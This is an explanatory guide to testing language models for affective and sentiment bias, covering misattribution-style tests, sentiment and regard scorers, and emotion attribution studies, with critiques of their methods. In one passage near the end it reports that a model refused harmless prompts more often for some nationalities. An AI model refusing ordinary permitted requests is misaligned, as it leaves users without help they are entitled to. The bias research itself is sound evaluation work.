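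Part of the explanation is that models often fail to infer a person's group from some cues. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users from explicit labels 99.3% of the time, but from names only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time, depending on the list of names. These percentages don't carry over to an affective test, because the cues described the user rather than a person to write about, and the model could answer only with yes, no or a sum of money. But an affective test could have the same weakness. A small gap between the results for Ethan and Kwame may only mean that the model hasn't linked the names with the groups.

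A tester can check this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which group each identifier suggests. The next step is to run the test with both names and nouns and, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, to report the results for each separately. In their data, three lists with hardly any names in common changed the answers in almost the same way, with correlations of about 0.99, so agreement between lists of names doesn't show that nouns would give the same result.

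Names can also suggest the wrong group or several groups at once. *ImplicitBBQ* cites Jean, a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and Sameer, which suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. The paper's own cues, such as wrinkles to suggest age, work for questions about traits but are risky in an affective test, because wrinkles may affect the mood of a sentence regardless of what the model associates with older people.

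### Which group counts as advantaged

MIST sorts every identifier into an advantaged or a disadvantaged group before scoring. American names, "slim", "young" and "sane" count as advantaged. Women also count as advantaged, while men and transgender people together make up the disadvantaged group, as in the word association half.

The gender coding seems to come from a misreading of the notation used by Bai and colleagues. In their decision test, they put Black people in the position that MIST reserves for the advantaged group, and a score of 1 means a decision against the marginalised group. Their results don't support the coding either, because models tended to link women with powerless words.

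A grouping mistake doesn't change the sentences or their labels, so nobody will notice it by reading the output. Suppose a model labels 60% of its sentences about women as comedy, 70% of those about men and 50% of those about transgender people. If the tester mistakenly groups transgender people with men as the advantaged group, and there are equal numbers of sentences about each, that group averages 60% and its gap with women is zero. This hides the fact that women are ten percentage points below men and ten above transgender people. The tester should calculate each group's rate before choosing a reference group, and give the reason for the choice.

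### Choosing and pairing the objects

The objects give the model a topic unrelated to any group. Li and colleagues picked them by hand. Most seem emotionally neutral, but "cloud" and "fence" may lead to gloomier sentences than "lamp" and "book". To get a baseline, the tester can ask the model to describe each object with no identifier in the prompt, then drop any object that nearly always gets the same label.

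How the objects are paired with the identifiers matters more. MIST randomly selects about a quarter of the 1,920 possible pairs, so each identifier is paired with about eight objects on average, and the set of objects differs between identifiers. If Ethan is paired with the lamp and the book, and Kwame with the fence and the cloud, the difference between their sentences is partly due to the objects.

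The tester can instead use counterfactual pairs, in which every name appears with every object. With five American names, five African names and all 30 objects, this takes 300 combinations, or 900 trials with three templates, which is fewer than MIST uses. It covers only one comparison, but the choice of objects can't cause a difference between the two sets of names. If a test has already been run without pairing, one sign that the choice of objects may be causing the gap is that the gap changes a lot when the tester removes two or three of them.

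### Comedy, tragedy and neither

Comedy and tragedy are genres, and they match good and bad feeling only loosely. Consider a constructed sentence written after the identifier "fat":

> The chair creaked, sagged and gave way, to general laughter.

MIST counts comedy as positive, even when the joke is at someone's expense. A solemn sentence about a bridge that has stood for three hundred years might be labelled "tragedy" just because it isn't funny.

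"Pleasant" and "unpleasant" refer directly to valence and make the test easier to compare with the experiments on people, but a model may call any well-written sentence pleasant. The tester can try both pairs by having the model label the saved sentences again with the other pair, and again with the two words in reverse order. In experiments by Pillaud and Ric, small changes to the response options reversed the effect in people, which is a good reason to do this. If a gap appears only with "comedy" and "tragedy", it concerns genre.

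MIST offers no neutral option, but some models answered neutrally anyway. Llama 2 70B did so in about 60% of trials. Li and colleagues suggest that sensitive identifiers may make a model indecisive, or that safety training may teach it to avoid emotional judgements. The first explanation fits poorly, because the rate of neutral answers was almost the same for advantaged and disadvantaged groups. A simpler explanation may be that most descriptions of a bottle are neither comedy nor tragedy.

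Offering "neutral" lets the model give an accurate answer to a bland sentence, but a cautious model may choose it every time, leaving nothing to compare. A forced choice avoids this but counts even a very slight leaning as a full answer for one side. Running some trials each way is a reasonable compromise. In both versions, the tester should record neutral answers, refusals and unreadable replies in separate columns. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, do something similar for a forced-choice association test, analysing whether a model complies with the task separately from which answer it picks. If a model gives usable answers for Ethan much more often than for Kwame, that is itself a difference between the groups, and discarding the unusable answers would hide it.

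### Separating the writing from the labelling

MIST instructs the model to think of the group and to write what it then judges. In the affect misattribution procedure, by contrast, people judge a symbol that the picture cannot alter.

A tragedy label can therefore arise in two ways. The model may write a gloomier sentence in response to Amina's name, or it may write the same kind of sentence for everyone but label Amina's more gloomily because her name is still in the conversation. The first matters to a charity worried about bleak summaries of tenants' letters, and the second to a company that uses a model to sort customers' messages by mood.

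A model's label can change even when the text stays the same. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) examined how models judge texts when given details about the author, such as age or education. These details shifted verdicts by about 23% on average for creative writing and 18% for answers to questions. The author's gender had a negligible effect, so not every identifier causes the problem. The models rarely mentioned the details when explaining their verdicts, and almost never mentioned age, so asking a model whether a name influenced its label is evidently not a reliable check.

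Splitting the trial into two conversations works better. The tester first collects and stores all the sentences. Then a rater labels each one without seeing the identifier, with "the person" in place of any name. The rater can be a group of people, another model, or the same model in a fresh conversation. Finally, the model being tested labels the stored sentences with the names swapped, so that a sentence written for Kwame now carries the name Ethan. If a sentence contains no name, the tester can swap the name in the opening request and place that request before the stored sentence.

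The table shows constructed results, as the share of sentences labelled "comedy". The same model does all the labelling.

| Sentences written for | Original name | Name removed | Names exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| Kwame | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Gap in points | 20 | 10 | 0 |

With the original names, the gap combines the effects of writing and labelling. With the names exchanged, the labelling effect works in the opposite direction. If the two effects simply add up, then:

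**writing effect = (original gap + exchanged gap) ÷ 2**

**labelling effect = (original gap − exchanged gap) ÷ 2**

Both come to 10 points here. An exchanged gap of 20 would have meant that the whole difference came from the writing, and a gap of −20 that it all came from the labelling. The middle column is a check on the assumption. It should show roughly the writing effect, as it does here. If it doesn't, the effect of a name depends on the sentence that contains it.

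Removing a name doesn't always hide the group. A sentence in which someone's grandmother sings in Twi, a language of Ghana, still suggests Kwame more than Ethan. The tester can ask the raters to guess the group, and if their guesses are clearly better than chance, they weren't blind. Such sentences also sound odd when the names are swapped, and the rater may react to the oddness. It helps to repeat the analysis without these sentences and report both results.

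### Student portraits and abstract textures

*Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the human experiment. The benchmark tests models that process both images and text for bias in education, and one of its three parts adapts the misattribution procedure. In each trial, the model receives a portrait of a student and then a grey abstract texture. The prompt calls the portrait a context reference, tells the model to focus "strictly on the second image", and asks whether that image feels pleasant or unpleasant. The model must choose one, state its confidence from 0 to 100 and give a one-sentence reason.

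This design removes the ambiguity in MIST because the model writes nothing before it judges and the textures come from the same fixed set for every group. It also gives the test a clear standard, since a model that follows the instruction perfectly will show no difference between groups.

The researchers generated the portraits with DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, varying gender, race, income, health and hobbies. GPT-5.2 checked each image against its description, and two experts in educational psychology checked the images again. About a tenth of the candidates failed. The researchers filtered the textures more strictly, keeping each one only if five models all rated it neutral. They used 20 of these textures with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero.

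The paper gives two figures for the number of portraits, 1,350 in the main text and 1,450 in the appendix. The number of affective trials per model is probably 1,450, because the benchmark's stated total of 9,700 test items only adds up with that figure. Anyone who reuses the images would need to count the files to confirm the number of portraits.

The models with the most safety training, such as GPT-5.2, gave uniformly positive ratings. The researchers call this a "positivity shield" and argue that it masks bias. LLaVA-v1.6, an open model with weaker constraints, gave ratings close to neutral. The models with more safety training also tended to favour students with poor health or low income. In the benchmark's association task, by contrast, models generally favoured healthy students.

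The uniformly positive ratings are hard to interpret because the ten models in the test, unlike the five that screened the textures, could not answer "neutral". A model that has to choose may call even a neutral texture "pleasant" every time, whatever portrait comes first. Trials with the texture alone, or after a plain grey rectangle like the one Bar-Anan and Nosek showed to people, would reveal this default if it exists. Without such trials, the high ratings don't show that the portraits had any effect, let alone that the models have a hidden bias.

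They also leave little room for differences between groups. If a model answers "pleasant" almost every time, only its stated confidence can vary, so a preference for one group may show up only as a confidence of 90 instead of 85. *Edu-MMBias* acknowledges that models differ in how well such numbers reflect their certainty. A tester should therefore publish the share of "pleasant" answers beside any score that includes confidence.

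The lean towards poor health and low income may reflect other differences between the portraits. The instructions to DALL-E 3 allowed a neutral, confident or slightly smiling expression, and they conveyed income through clothing and background. If the students with a chronic condition smiled more often, a reaction to the smiles would look like sympathy for illness. People could rate the portraits for expression, brightness and colour to check for this. A stronger design would edit a single portrait so that only the sign of illness or income changes.

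The prompt may also have influenced the answers. It opens by telling the model it is an "unbiased educational evaluator", which makes the test's purpose easy to guess. A tester who wants to know how models respond in ordinary use should leave that line out, or run the test with and without it.

### Open questions and an outside scorer

Guidetti and Ryan (2026), in *From Minds to Models*, left out the labelling question. They wrote 14 requests, such as "Describe a brave leader", and made a version of each for eight racial categories, plus a control that named no race. They sent each of the 126 prompts once to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. A separate commercial tool then scored the 378 answers from −1 to 1, so the models did not score their own text.

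The average was highest for European people, at 0.60, and lowest for Middle Eastern people, at 0.27. The control prompts, which named no race, averaged 0.35, below six of the eight categories. Including a control is useful because it shows that the average for Latino people, 0.39, was slightly above the average for prompts that name no race, though well below the European one. The control isn't a perfect baseline, however, because its prompts also asked where the person or custom came from.

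The evidence that race made any difference is weak. The overall effect was barely significant (p = 0.042) and disappeared when Guidetti and Ryan repeated the analysis on ranks, which suits such uneven scores better. No two categories differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. With only 14 answers per category from each model, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. As a useful check on the choice of identifier, it tested both "Native American" and "Indigenous American", and their averages were close (0.48 and 0.51).

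Guidetti and Ryan also point out that a sentiment score cannot separate a model's bias from the subject of its text. An answer about an Indigenous Australian leader may mention dispossession because it is part of the leader's life, and this will lower the score even if the portrayal is admiring. Asking a model to describe a bottle or a bridge largely avoids this problem. But that task is very different from what people normally ask a model to do, so a tester with enough time should run both kinds of prompt.

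Guidetti and Ryan didn't keep the dates of their runs, and the spreadsheet add-in they used showed only general model names, so nobody can tell exactly which versions they tested. A tester should save the date, exact model version, settings, full prompt and unedited answer for every trial. Raters can relabel saved sentences years later, but nobody outside the company can collect new ones from a model after it has been withdrawn.

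## Measuring the sentiment of freely written text

A tester can also avoid mentioning valence to the model and use a separate tool to rate the text afterwards, as Guidetti and Ryan did. The tester writes counterfactual pairs of prompts and collects many answers to each prompt. The tool then rates every answer, and the tester compares the groups. For example, a model might write 500 short stories about Ethan's first day in a new job and 500 about Kwame's. If the tool rates 70% of Ethan's stories and 62% of Kwame's as positive, the gap is eight percentage points.

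The prompts don't mention feelings, and the text is close to what ordinary users read. However, the result depends on a scorer, which may get a sentence's sentiment wrong or give different scores to similar sentences about different groups.

### Writing the prompts

The simplest prompt is a sentence stem. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used stems such as "The White man was very" and collected 800 continuations of each. The researchers then used SentiWordNet, a list that rates words from −100 to 100, to score the words that appeared unusually often with each race. "Black" had the lowest score in five of the seven models they analysed. The paper warns that such stems make race the topic, so the results don't show how a model writes when race comes up in passing.

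Small changes to a stem can change the results. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its model Gopher, reports that changing "was" to "is" in a stem about gender and occupation altered the trends. A tester should therefore use several stems and check whether the gap has the same direction in each.

Sentence stems suit base models, which continue a text, better than chat models, which are built to answer requests. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) used the stems "We are" and "They are". According to its 2023 preprint, GPT-4 typically replied that the message seemed to have been cut off. When the researchers asked for help finishing the sentence, they got near-copies of "We are ready to tackle any challenge that comes our way." They got more varied answers by putting a random sentence from the web before the request.

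Asking for a longer text avoids the problem. *Position is Power* (2025) asked models for 200 words on each of 50 demographic groups. Because the group is the subject of such a request, a model is likely to write an encyclopaedia entry, including any relevant history. A tester who wants to know how the model writes about a person who happens to belong to a group would do better to ask for a story, such as one about Kwame's first day at work.

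The wording of a prompt also affects which results are possible. Guidetti and Ryan's 14 questions, which include "Describe a compassionate teacher" and "Explain a common wedding tradition", all ask about admirable people, achievements or celebrations. These topics raise sentiment scores for every group and give a model little opportunity to write anything unkind. A prompt about an ordinary day allows both positive and negative responses.

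### How many answers, and a control

Two groups will differ a little by chance even if the model treats them alike. Suppose each group has n independent answers and about half of them are positive. In 95% of such tests, the measured difference between the two positive rates will lie within this distance of the true one:

**margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ n)**

| Answers per group | Margin, in percentage points |
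|---|---|
| 14 | 37 |
| 100 | 14 |
| 500 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 2 |

With 500 stories per name, the eight-point gap between Ethan and Kwame is only slightly larger than the margin of error. Hu and colleagues collected 1,000 sentences per model for each of their two stems, enough to detect a gap of about five points.

Collecting more continuations doesn't make up for having few prompt stems. A thousand continuations of a single stem give a precise result for that stem, but the result may not hold for others. Ten stems with 100 continuations each are usually more informative.

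The tester should also include prompts that mention no group. The Gopher analysis turned "The Christian person could" into "The person could", because writers often leave out whatever their culture treats as the default. People seldom write "the white man" if they assume readers will picture one anyway. A text about "the person" may therefore implicitly describe a member of the majority, so the control isn't free of group associations.

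### How the scorers work

A word list is the oldest kind of scorer. VADER, a widely used one, adds up ratings of the words in a text and adjusts them with rules for context, such as a preceding "not". It then squeezes the total, x, into a score between −1 and 1:

**score = x ÷ √(x² + 15)**

A sentence whose only listed word has a rating of 2 scores 0.46, and a second such word raises the score to 0.72. The tester has to choose cut-offs to turn these scores into labels. In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) counted a text as positive if it scored 0.5 or more, whereas Hu and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.05 for tweets. The sentence with one positive word is neutral under the first rule and positive under the second, so the share of texts labelled positive may differ between two studies only because they used different cut-offs.

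The formula also makes VADER a poor choice for long texts. A total of 20 gives 0.98 and a total of 30 gives 0.99, so an essay with ten pleasant words scores almost the same as one with fifteen. Scoring each sentence and averaging the results avoids this.

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, so it can account for phrasing that a word list misses. It also learns word associations that are specific to those texts. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) scored text about men, women and nationalities with a classifier trained on film reviews, in which "unpredictable" is often praise. Hu and colleagues chose a classifier trained on tweets, a version of RoBERTa, which is a language model that researchers often adapt for sorting texts. They argue that it suits their single sentences, which are about as long as a social media post.

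A language model can also score sentiment. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3 a few labelled examples and had it label sentences as positive, negative or neutral, alongside commercial classifiers from Aliyun and Baidu. Each sentence received the majority label, or DeepSeek's label if all three differed.

### Why tone and regard differ

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, showed that a correct sentiment score can still miss how a text presents a group. Given the stem "The Black man worked as", OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote "a pimp for 15 years". Two popular sentiment tools rated the sentence neutral because it contains no emotional words. The researchers therefore proposed measuring how a text presents a group separately from sentiment, and called this measure regard. In their example "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone",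 where XYZ stands for the group, the sentiment is negative but the regard is positive.

To find out how often sentiment and regard differ, they wrote ten stems, five about respect ("was described as") and five about occupation ("worked as"), and combined each with six groups. For each combination, they took three continuations that VADER rated positive and three that it rated negative, 360 in all. Three people labelled each one for sentiment and regard without seeing the group. The table gives the rank correlations for the 302 sentences that received a clear label.

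| What the correlation compares | Respect | Occupation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's sentiment and regard labels | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| VADER and people's sentiment labels | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and people's regard labels | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In sentences about respect, tone and regard are nearly the same because the adjectives express the praise or blame. They can differ in sentences about occupations, because "pimp" and "judge" are both neutral in tone. The figures for VADER probably overstate how well it performs, because Sheng and colleagues left out every sentence that it rated neutral, and it rates the pimp sentence neutral.

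They then trained BERT, a Google language model similar to RoBERTa, to label regard. On 500 GPT-2 continuations per group for each kind of stem, it labeled regard negative more often for Black and gay people with both kinds of stem. Men fared worse with respect stems, and women with occupation stems. The gaps in negative regard were generally wider than those in negative sentiment, so a tester who used only VADER would have underestimated the bias.

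GPT-2 is now an old model, and recent ones seldom produce text so crude. But a text's tone still differs from its regard for the group it describes, as in the Wikipedia continuations that Weeber and colleagues scored.

The regard classifier learned from 212 sentences about men and women, Black and White people, and gay and straight people, so there is little reason to trust it on disability or religion. Dhamala and colleagues used it only for gender and for two racial groups. For other groups, the tester can instead ask a language model how a text presents a particular person. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) does this with politicians, using models to label the sentiment towards the named person regardless of the sentence's overall sentiment.

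### Agreement with human readers

| Scorer | Texts that people labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| VADER, in Sheng and colleagues | 302 sentences, chosen by VADER score | rank correlation 0.74 |
| VADER, in Dhamala and colleagues | 1,960 texts about actors | 80.6% same label, rank correlation 0.52 |
| Regard classifier, in Sheng and colleagues | 30 sentences | 78% to 79% same label |
| Two classifiers and DeepSeek-V3, by vote | 200 sentences | 83.5% same label |

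These similar figures measure different things. The regard classifier's accuracy comes from 30 sentences, so each one changes it by more than three percentage points. The 83.5% is the result of the vote, not of DeepSeek alone. Three of the study's authors supplied the human labels, discussing each sentence until they agreed. They describe the exercise as a reliability check and treat their main findings as evidence of direction only.

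VADER's score of 80.6% is not much higher than the roughly 75% that a tool would get by calling every text neutral. The error rates that Dhamala and colleagues publish imply that people called about three-quarters of the texts neutral. VADER found only 53% of the texts that people considered negative, and people agreed with only 46% of its negative labels.

Such errors can hide a real difference even if they are equally common for both groups. On these figures, VADER would label 53% of the truly negative texts as negative, along with about 3% of the others. If the groups' true shares of negative texts differed by ten percentage points, the measured gap would be only about five. Errors that are more common for one group are worse, because they can create a gap where none exists.

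A tester should therefore have people label the sentiment of a few hundred of the model's own answers with the social group hidden. The tester should report the scorer's errors separately for each group and label, because overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most.

### When the scorer itself is biased

The standard way to check a scorer is to give it sentences identical except for the person mentioned, such as "Ethan feels angry" and "Kwame feels angry". Any difference in the scores must then come from the scorer. Kiritchenko and Mohammad built a collection of such sentences, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, for a 2018 study of two hundred sentiment systems. *Scaling Language Models* cites their study as evidence that sentiment classifiers are subject to bias.

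*Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023) used the same corpus to test language models trained to predict emotions. In one set of results, the predicted intensity of anger differed by an average of 0.048 between European American and African American versions of a sentence, and by 0.017 between male and female versions. On a second collection of sentences, the racial difference was only 0.004, so a small difference on one collection doesn't show that a model is unbiased.

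More recent work points the same way but isolates the cause less well. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found that VADER scored phrases about sexual minorities 0.054 lower than phrases about the majority, while regard scores hardly changed. The phrases may have differed in more than the group's name, so bias in VADER isn't the only possible explanation. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers' output with the emotion labels that writers gave their own posts, using more than a million posts. Across 414 combinations of classifier and emotion, error rates were consistently higher for posts by men. This bias concerns who wrote the text, not whom it describes, but it could distort a test in which a model writes in the voice of a man or a woman.

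Masking the group reduces the problem, though other words can still reveal the group. Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person", and religions and professions with "XYZ", before scoring. Masking also prevents a word list from counting names such as Joy and Grace as pleasant words. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* reports that using fictional names instead did not make its models fully neutral.

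Swapping the names in stored answers separates writing from labelling in an affective attribution test, and it can also check any scorer for bias. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) applies the same principle to Bengali sentiment models, averaging the difference in score between paired sentences that express different identities. If the swap changes the scores by 0.03, the scorer accounts for most of a 0.04 gap between groups.

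Using several scorers and keeping their results separate gives further protection, because a tester can see whether a gap appears with every scorer or with only one. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a large collection of online posts about social groups, stores each sentiment model's labels in a separate column. Its users can average the labels, take a vote or keep only the posts on which the models agree. They can also treat disagreement as a sign that a post is hard to interpret.

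### "We are" and "They are"

The study by Hu and colleagues shows how much results depend on the scorer. Social psychologists find that people tend to favour groups they belong to (ingroups) and to be hostile towards others (outgroups). The researchers looked for this pattern by comparing sentences that began "We are" with sentences that began "They are". They tested 77 models, and the 56 that were prompted with only these opening words produced 112,000 sentences. The preprint reports how three scorers labelled these sentences. One of them, LIWC, counts words from lists of positive and negative terms.

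| Scorer | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 39.7% | 16.9% |
| VADER | 48.8% | 14.2% |
| LIWC | 43.5% | 9.5% |

VADER labelled about 10,000 more sentences as positive than RoBERTa did. A positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scorer produced it, and one model's VADER rate can't be fairly compared with another's RoBERTa rate.

By the RoBERTa labels, 47.6% of the "We are" sentences were positive and 11.8% were negative, compared with 31.8% and 22.0% of the "They are" sentences. Ten other scoring methods broadly agreed with these results. In this case, the choice of scorer affected the level of measured sentiment much more than the direction of the difference between the stems, though a smaller difference might have disappeared under another scorer.

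Hu and colleagues describe a "We are" sentence as 93% more likely to be positive, based on an odds ratio of 1.93 adjusted for sentence length and variety of words. Odds are the number of positive sentences divided by the number of all others, so they grow faster than the share of positive sentences. That share is about 50% higher for "We are" (47.6% ÷ 31.8% = 1.50). Similarly, "115% more likely" to be negative corresponds to a share about 86% higher. Readers who take the published percentages as increases in share will overestimate both effects.

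With the bare stems, 52 of the 56 models favoured "we" and 50 were more negative about "they". The researchers also analysed human-written sentences from four collections of web text used to train models, and found odds ratios of about 1.7 for both effects. Models further trained to follow instructions or match human preferences generally showed smaller differences. GPT-4 showed practically no difference, with ratios of 1.04 and 1.00.

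But these models received a different prompt, and the prompt can change the result substantially. Gemma-7B-IT, a small Google chat model, had an odds ratio of 8.66 for negative "They are" sentences when given only the stem. With the request that included a random web sentence, the ratio was 1.27 and no longer statistically significant. One prompt is therefore not enough to judge whether this model is hostile or fair.

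Filtering can also distort the scores. The researchers discarded very short sentences and those that shared five consecutive words with another sentence. This left 62% of GPT-4's "We are" sentences but 84% of its "They are" sentences. If a model writes the same cheerful line about "we" hundreds of times, the filter removes most of the copies, and the remaining sentences no longer represent what the model usually writes. Testers who have to filter should report scores with and without the repeated answers.

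The two stems also differ in more than group membership. Companies introduce themselves with "we are", and "they" can refer to shoes or bacteria. To check whether such differences explained the results, the researchers controlled for each sentence's topic in 51 models. The preference for "we" remained in 44 of them and the negativity about "they" in 37, so topic explains some of the difference but not most of it.

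### Race in the answers of three GPT models

Guidetti and Ryan's study compared eight racial categories and a control but had too few answers, with only 14 per condition from each model. A scoring tool labeled each answer positive, negative or neutral and gave it a number. Guidetti and Ryan kept the number for positive answers, made it negative for negative ones and counted neutral answers as zero.

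They then compared the variation between conditions with the variation within them. The ratio of the two, F, is about 1 when the condition makes no difference. They report F(8, 351) = 2.04, p = .042, where the numbers in brackets reflect the nine conditions and the 378 answers. Race accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores. They detected no difference between the three models (F = 0.07) or between the models' racial patterns (F = 0.23).

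The scores cluster at zero and have fixed limits, so they don't suit this kind of analysis. The effect disappeared in the analysis of ranks (F = 1.53, p = .145), which is therefore a strong reason to doubt it.

No pair of conditions differed significantly after correction. Before correction, European answers (mean 0.60) differed from Indigenous Australian answers (mean 0.28) with p = .005. Guidetti and Ryan chose this pair from 36 after seeing the data, and they report the comparison only as an idea for later research. With 36 comparisons, one or two will fall below .05 by chance, and a simple correction would require a p-value of about .0014.

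Each model answered each prompt only once, so there is no way to tell whether a gloomy answer about a Middle Eastern scientist is due to the category or to chance. The paper acknowledges this flaw and recommends collecting ten or more answers per prompt.

The analysis also treats the 378 answers as independent, although the same 14 questions recur in every condition. "Describe a brave leader" probably produces warm text for every group, and "Explain a common wedding tradition" flatter text. The analysis counts these differences between questions as random noise. A better analysis would compare the groups within each question. Guidetti and Ryan say that this could make the racial effect either clearer or weaker, so the p-value of .042 isn't definitive.

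The categories also differ in scope. "African American" is a US census category, "Asian" covers a continent, and "Indigenous Australian" refers to the first peoples of one country. Texts about these groups will therefore differ in how specific they are, regardless of the model's associations.

### Older benchmarks and newer models

BOLD, the benchmark that GPT-4 later appeared to pass, was designed to use more natural prompts. Dhamala and colleagues took 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia, covering 43 groups defined by profession, gender, race, religion or political ideology. They had older models such as GPT-2 continue them and used the original Wikipedia sentences as a human baseline. Across all these texts, VADER labelled as negative 8.2% of those about African Americans, 7.5% of those about European Americans and 4.9% of those about Asian Americans.

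For gender, sentiment and regard gave opposite results. Texts about men were more often negative in sentiment (6.9%, against 4.7% for women), yet men received positive regard more often than women in every source, including Wikipedia. Some groups also had very few prompts. Hinduism had the lowest negative rate of any religion, but this was based on only 12 prompts.

The Gopher analysis, published in the same year, scored the sentiment of continuations about races, religions, countries and occupations from 0 to 1. Some groups had notably lower average scores, and larger models showed no clear improvement. The paper notes that Gopher often used words such as "flee" and "escape" when describing Syria, and that forcing the same sentiment for every country might erase the countries' histories.

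Researchers still use BOLD's prompts with newer models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) gave 2,219 of them to two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, and measured negative regard in the one-sentence answers. It varied the user's identity rather than the group described. In some prompts the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man, and in others the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English. Dialect prompts led to more negative content than Standard English ones, especially about politics and religion. The tester's phrasing can therefore shift the scores, though the study doesn't show how the models write about Black or Singaporean people.

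Comparable scores for open-ended text from the leading commercial models of late 2026 don't appear to be public. Anyone choosing between those models will have to collect and score the text themselves, preferably with prompts from the model's intended task.

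## Asking what emotion a member of a group would feel

In an emotion attribution task, the tester describes an event and a person from some group, and the model names the emotion the person would feel or rates how strongly they would feel it. A tester can use this task instead of scoring a text for sentiment.

### Prediction, performance and evaluation

Suppose Amina's heating broke three weeks ago and her landlord hasn't replied. A tester can ask the model three easily confused questions: how Amina feels, how the model feels after being told "You are Amina", and whether Amina is being reasonable.

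A model asked how Amina feels has to predict her emotion, and the prediction can be right or wrong because Amina could give the answer herself. If the model is told to be Amina, it plays a role and may exaggerate whatever makes that role recognisable. Asking whether she is reasonable requires the model to evaluate her. A model can predict that Amina is angry and describe her anger as either justified or excessive, so the emotion alone doesn't show how favourably the model presents her.

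Researchers mostly test this with role-play. The results show which emotions a model associates with a label such as "a woman", but they don't show that it presents women badly.

### Anger for men and sadness for women

*Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) uses events from ISEAR, an international survey in which people described situations that had made them feel one of seven emotions. The researchers gave 7,586 of these events to GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They told each model to answer as a man and as a woman, using three versions of the role instruction, and to name in one word the main emotion that person would feel. This produced 227,580 answers, of which 212,936 remained after the researchers removed those longer than one word.

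The table shows the totals for six emotions. The percentages are shares of the 113,790 prompts for each gender.

| Emotion | As a man | As a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 (11.6%) | 7,042 (6.2%) |
| Frustration | 9,419 (8.3%) | 5,990 (5.3%) |
| Pride | 3,275 (2.9%) | 1,392 (1.2%) |
| Fear | 10,604 (9.3%) | 12,589 (11.1%) |
| Sadness | 6,886 (6.1%) | 10,635 (9.3%) |
| Joy | 4,415 (3.9%) | 6,520 (5.7%) |

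According to the paper, the models "overwhelmingly" link anger with men and sadness with women. The differences are large in relative terms, but most answers for either gender were neither anger nor sadness. When the models answered "anger" for a man, they also answered "anger" for a woman in 53% of cases.

The size of the difference depends on the model. Llama 2 70B answered "anger" 3,270 times as a man and 645 times as a woman, about five times as often. For GPT-4 the counts were 1,607 and 878, and for Mistral 3,109 and 2,608. All five models differ by gender in the same direction on the six emotions in the table, but they disagree on some others. For example, Llama 2 7B gave shame more often to women, while the other four gave it more often to men.

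As in a word association test, a small preference can produce a lopsided result. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so each model always gave its most likely word. If a model gives "anger" a 51% probability and "sadness" 49% when it plays a man, and the reverse when it plays a woman, it will answer "anger" for every man and "sadness" for every woman. Collecting many answers at a higher temperature would show how small the preference is.

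### What a valence score would miss

One of the ISEAR events was a serious argument with a dear person. Playing a woman, Llama 2 7B answered "sadness" and explained that the argument might have damaged the relationship. Playing a man, it answered "anger" and described a natural instinct to defend himself. The woman who had reported the event said she felt anger.

Anger and sadness are both negative, so a test of valence might treat them as the same. But anger implies that someone has wronged you and you might do something about it, whereas sadness implies a loss you can do little about. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues describe the change from anger to sadness as a move away from agency. The difference could matter in the housing charity's summaries of tenants' letters. If a summary describes a tenant as "sad about the damp" rather than "angry about the damp", the tenant may get sympathy but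 no repair, because the landlord has no clear complaint to answer.

Grouping positive emotions can hide a difference in the same way. The models answered with joy or pride 7,690 times for men and 7,912 times for women, a difference of 3%. A tester who counted both emotions only as positive would see almost no difference, although the models attributed pride to men more than twice as often as to women, and joy to women about one and a half times as often as to men.

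Whether anger is a flattering label can depend on the group. It may make a man sound assertive, but it also matches a long-standing stereotype of Black people. Testers should therefore publish the count for each emotion before grouping emotions as positive or negative.

### Newer models and other groups

*From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey with 110 nationalities and four models, including GPT-4o mini. The models attributed shame more often to people from Asia-Pacific countries, fear and joy to people from African countries, and embarrassment to people from Western Europe. When the role also included gender, the models still attributed more anger to men and more sadness and fear to women, but attributed joy about equally to both.

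Refusals also varied by region. Llama 3.2 3B refused 6.0% of the prompts for Asia-Pacific nationalities and between 3.3% and 3.8% for the other regions. For North Korea, it refused even a prompt about something as harmless as getting into a crowded bus.

*AI Will Always Love You*, a 2025 study that gave models the roles of romantic partners, found a similar pattern for anger. Llama 3 70B chose anger more often in male roles than in female or gender-neutral ones, and most often as a husband.

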